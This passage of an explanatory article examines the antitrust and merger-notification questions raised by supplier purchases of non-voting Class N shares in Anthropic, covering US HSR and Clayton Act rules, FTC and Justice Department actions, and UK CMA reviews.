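Except in Google's case, the share purchases are too small to affect how hard a supplier bargains with Anthropic. If Google overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion, it would bear about $133 million of the cost through its 13 per cent stake. If Broadcom did the same, it would bear about $0.9 million through its placement shares.

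### Why the shares' lack of votes matters to regulators

The seven purchases probably needed no notification under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before large acquisitions and then usually to wait 30 days. Even TSMC Partners paid well over three times the main 2026 threshold of about $134 million, but the only shares the Act covers are those that let their owner vote for directors, and Class N shares do not.

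Class N shares generally gain votes on resale, but this probably would not have changed whether the buyers had to make a filing in November. The rules exempt purchases of convertible shares that do not yet carry a vote. The later conversion may require a filing, and that duty would normally fall on the next owner.

Voting shares could have delayed the placement, which closed ten days after Anthropic first named the buyers. The law exempts a purchase from filing and waiting if it is made purely for investment and leaves the buyer with no more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares. Google's existing shares carry no votes, so buying $10 billion of Class A shares would have left it far below that limit. But officials have long doubted that a competitor can count as a passive investor, so Google might still have had to file and wait.

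A deal that needs no notification can still be illegal. The Clayton Act bans share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the shares carry votes, and the antitrust agencies can sue after a deal has closed. Their 2023 merger guidelines list three dangers of a minority stake in a rival, which are that the owner may influence the rival, compete less aggressively with it, or learn its confidential plans. These concerns apply most to Google because its Gemini models compete with Claude.

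### What the authorities have said and done

In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, the pattern critics call circular. The staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for a developer to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report.

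In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's monopoly in internet search, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It withdrew that request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The judge's ruling that September let Google keep its Anthropic shares.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Anthropic's main partnerships, with Amazon and Google, in 2024 and did not open a full investigation into either. It decided that the Amazon partnership did not qualify for review, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold that then applied. It found that Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

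The turnover test may not exclude Anthropic for much longer. Parliament raised the threshold to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster. The CMA would still have to find that a supplier has material influence over the company. A supplier can have this without votes if its financing or commercial ties give it enough sway over Anthropic's policy. Google's ties to Anthropic are much larger than they were in 2024, although the placement replaced $10 billion of conditional financing with shares that carry no conditions.

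No US or UK authority appears to have announced a review of the placement by early December 2026. The CMA normally has four months after a deal's completion becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation, so the deadline here would be around 20 March 2027. The US agencies have no comparable deadline.
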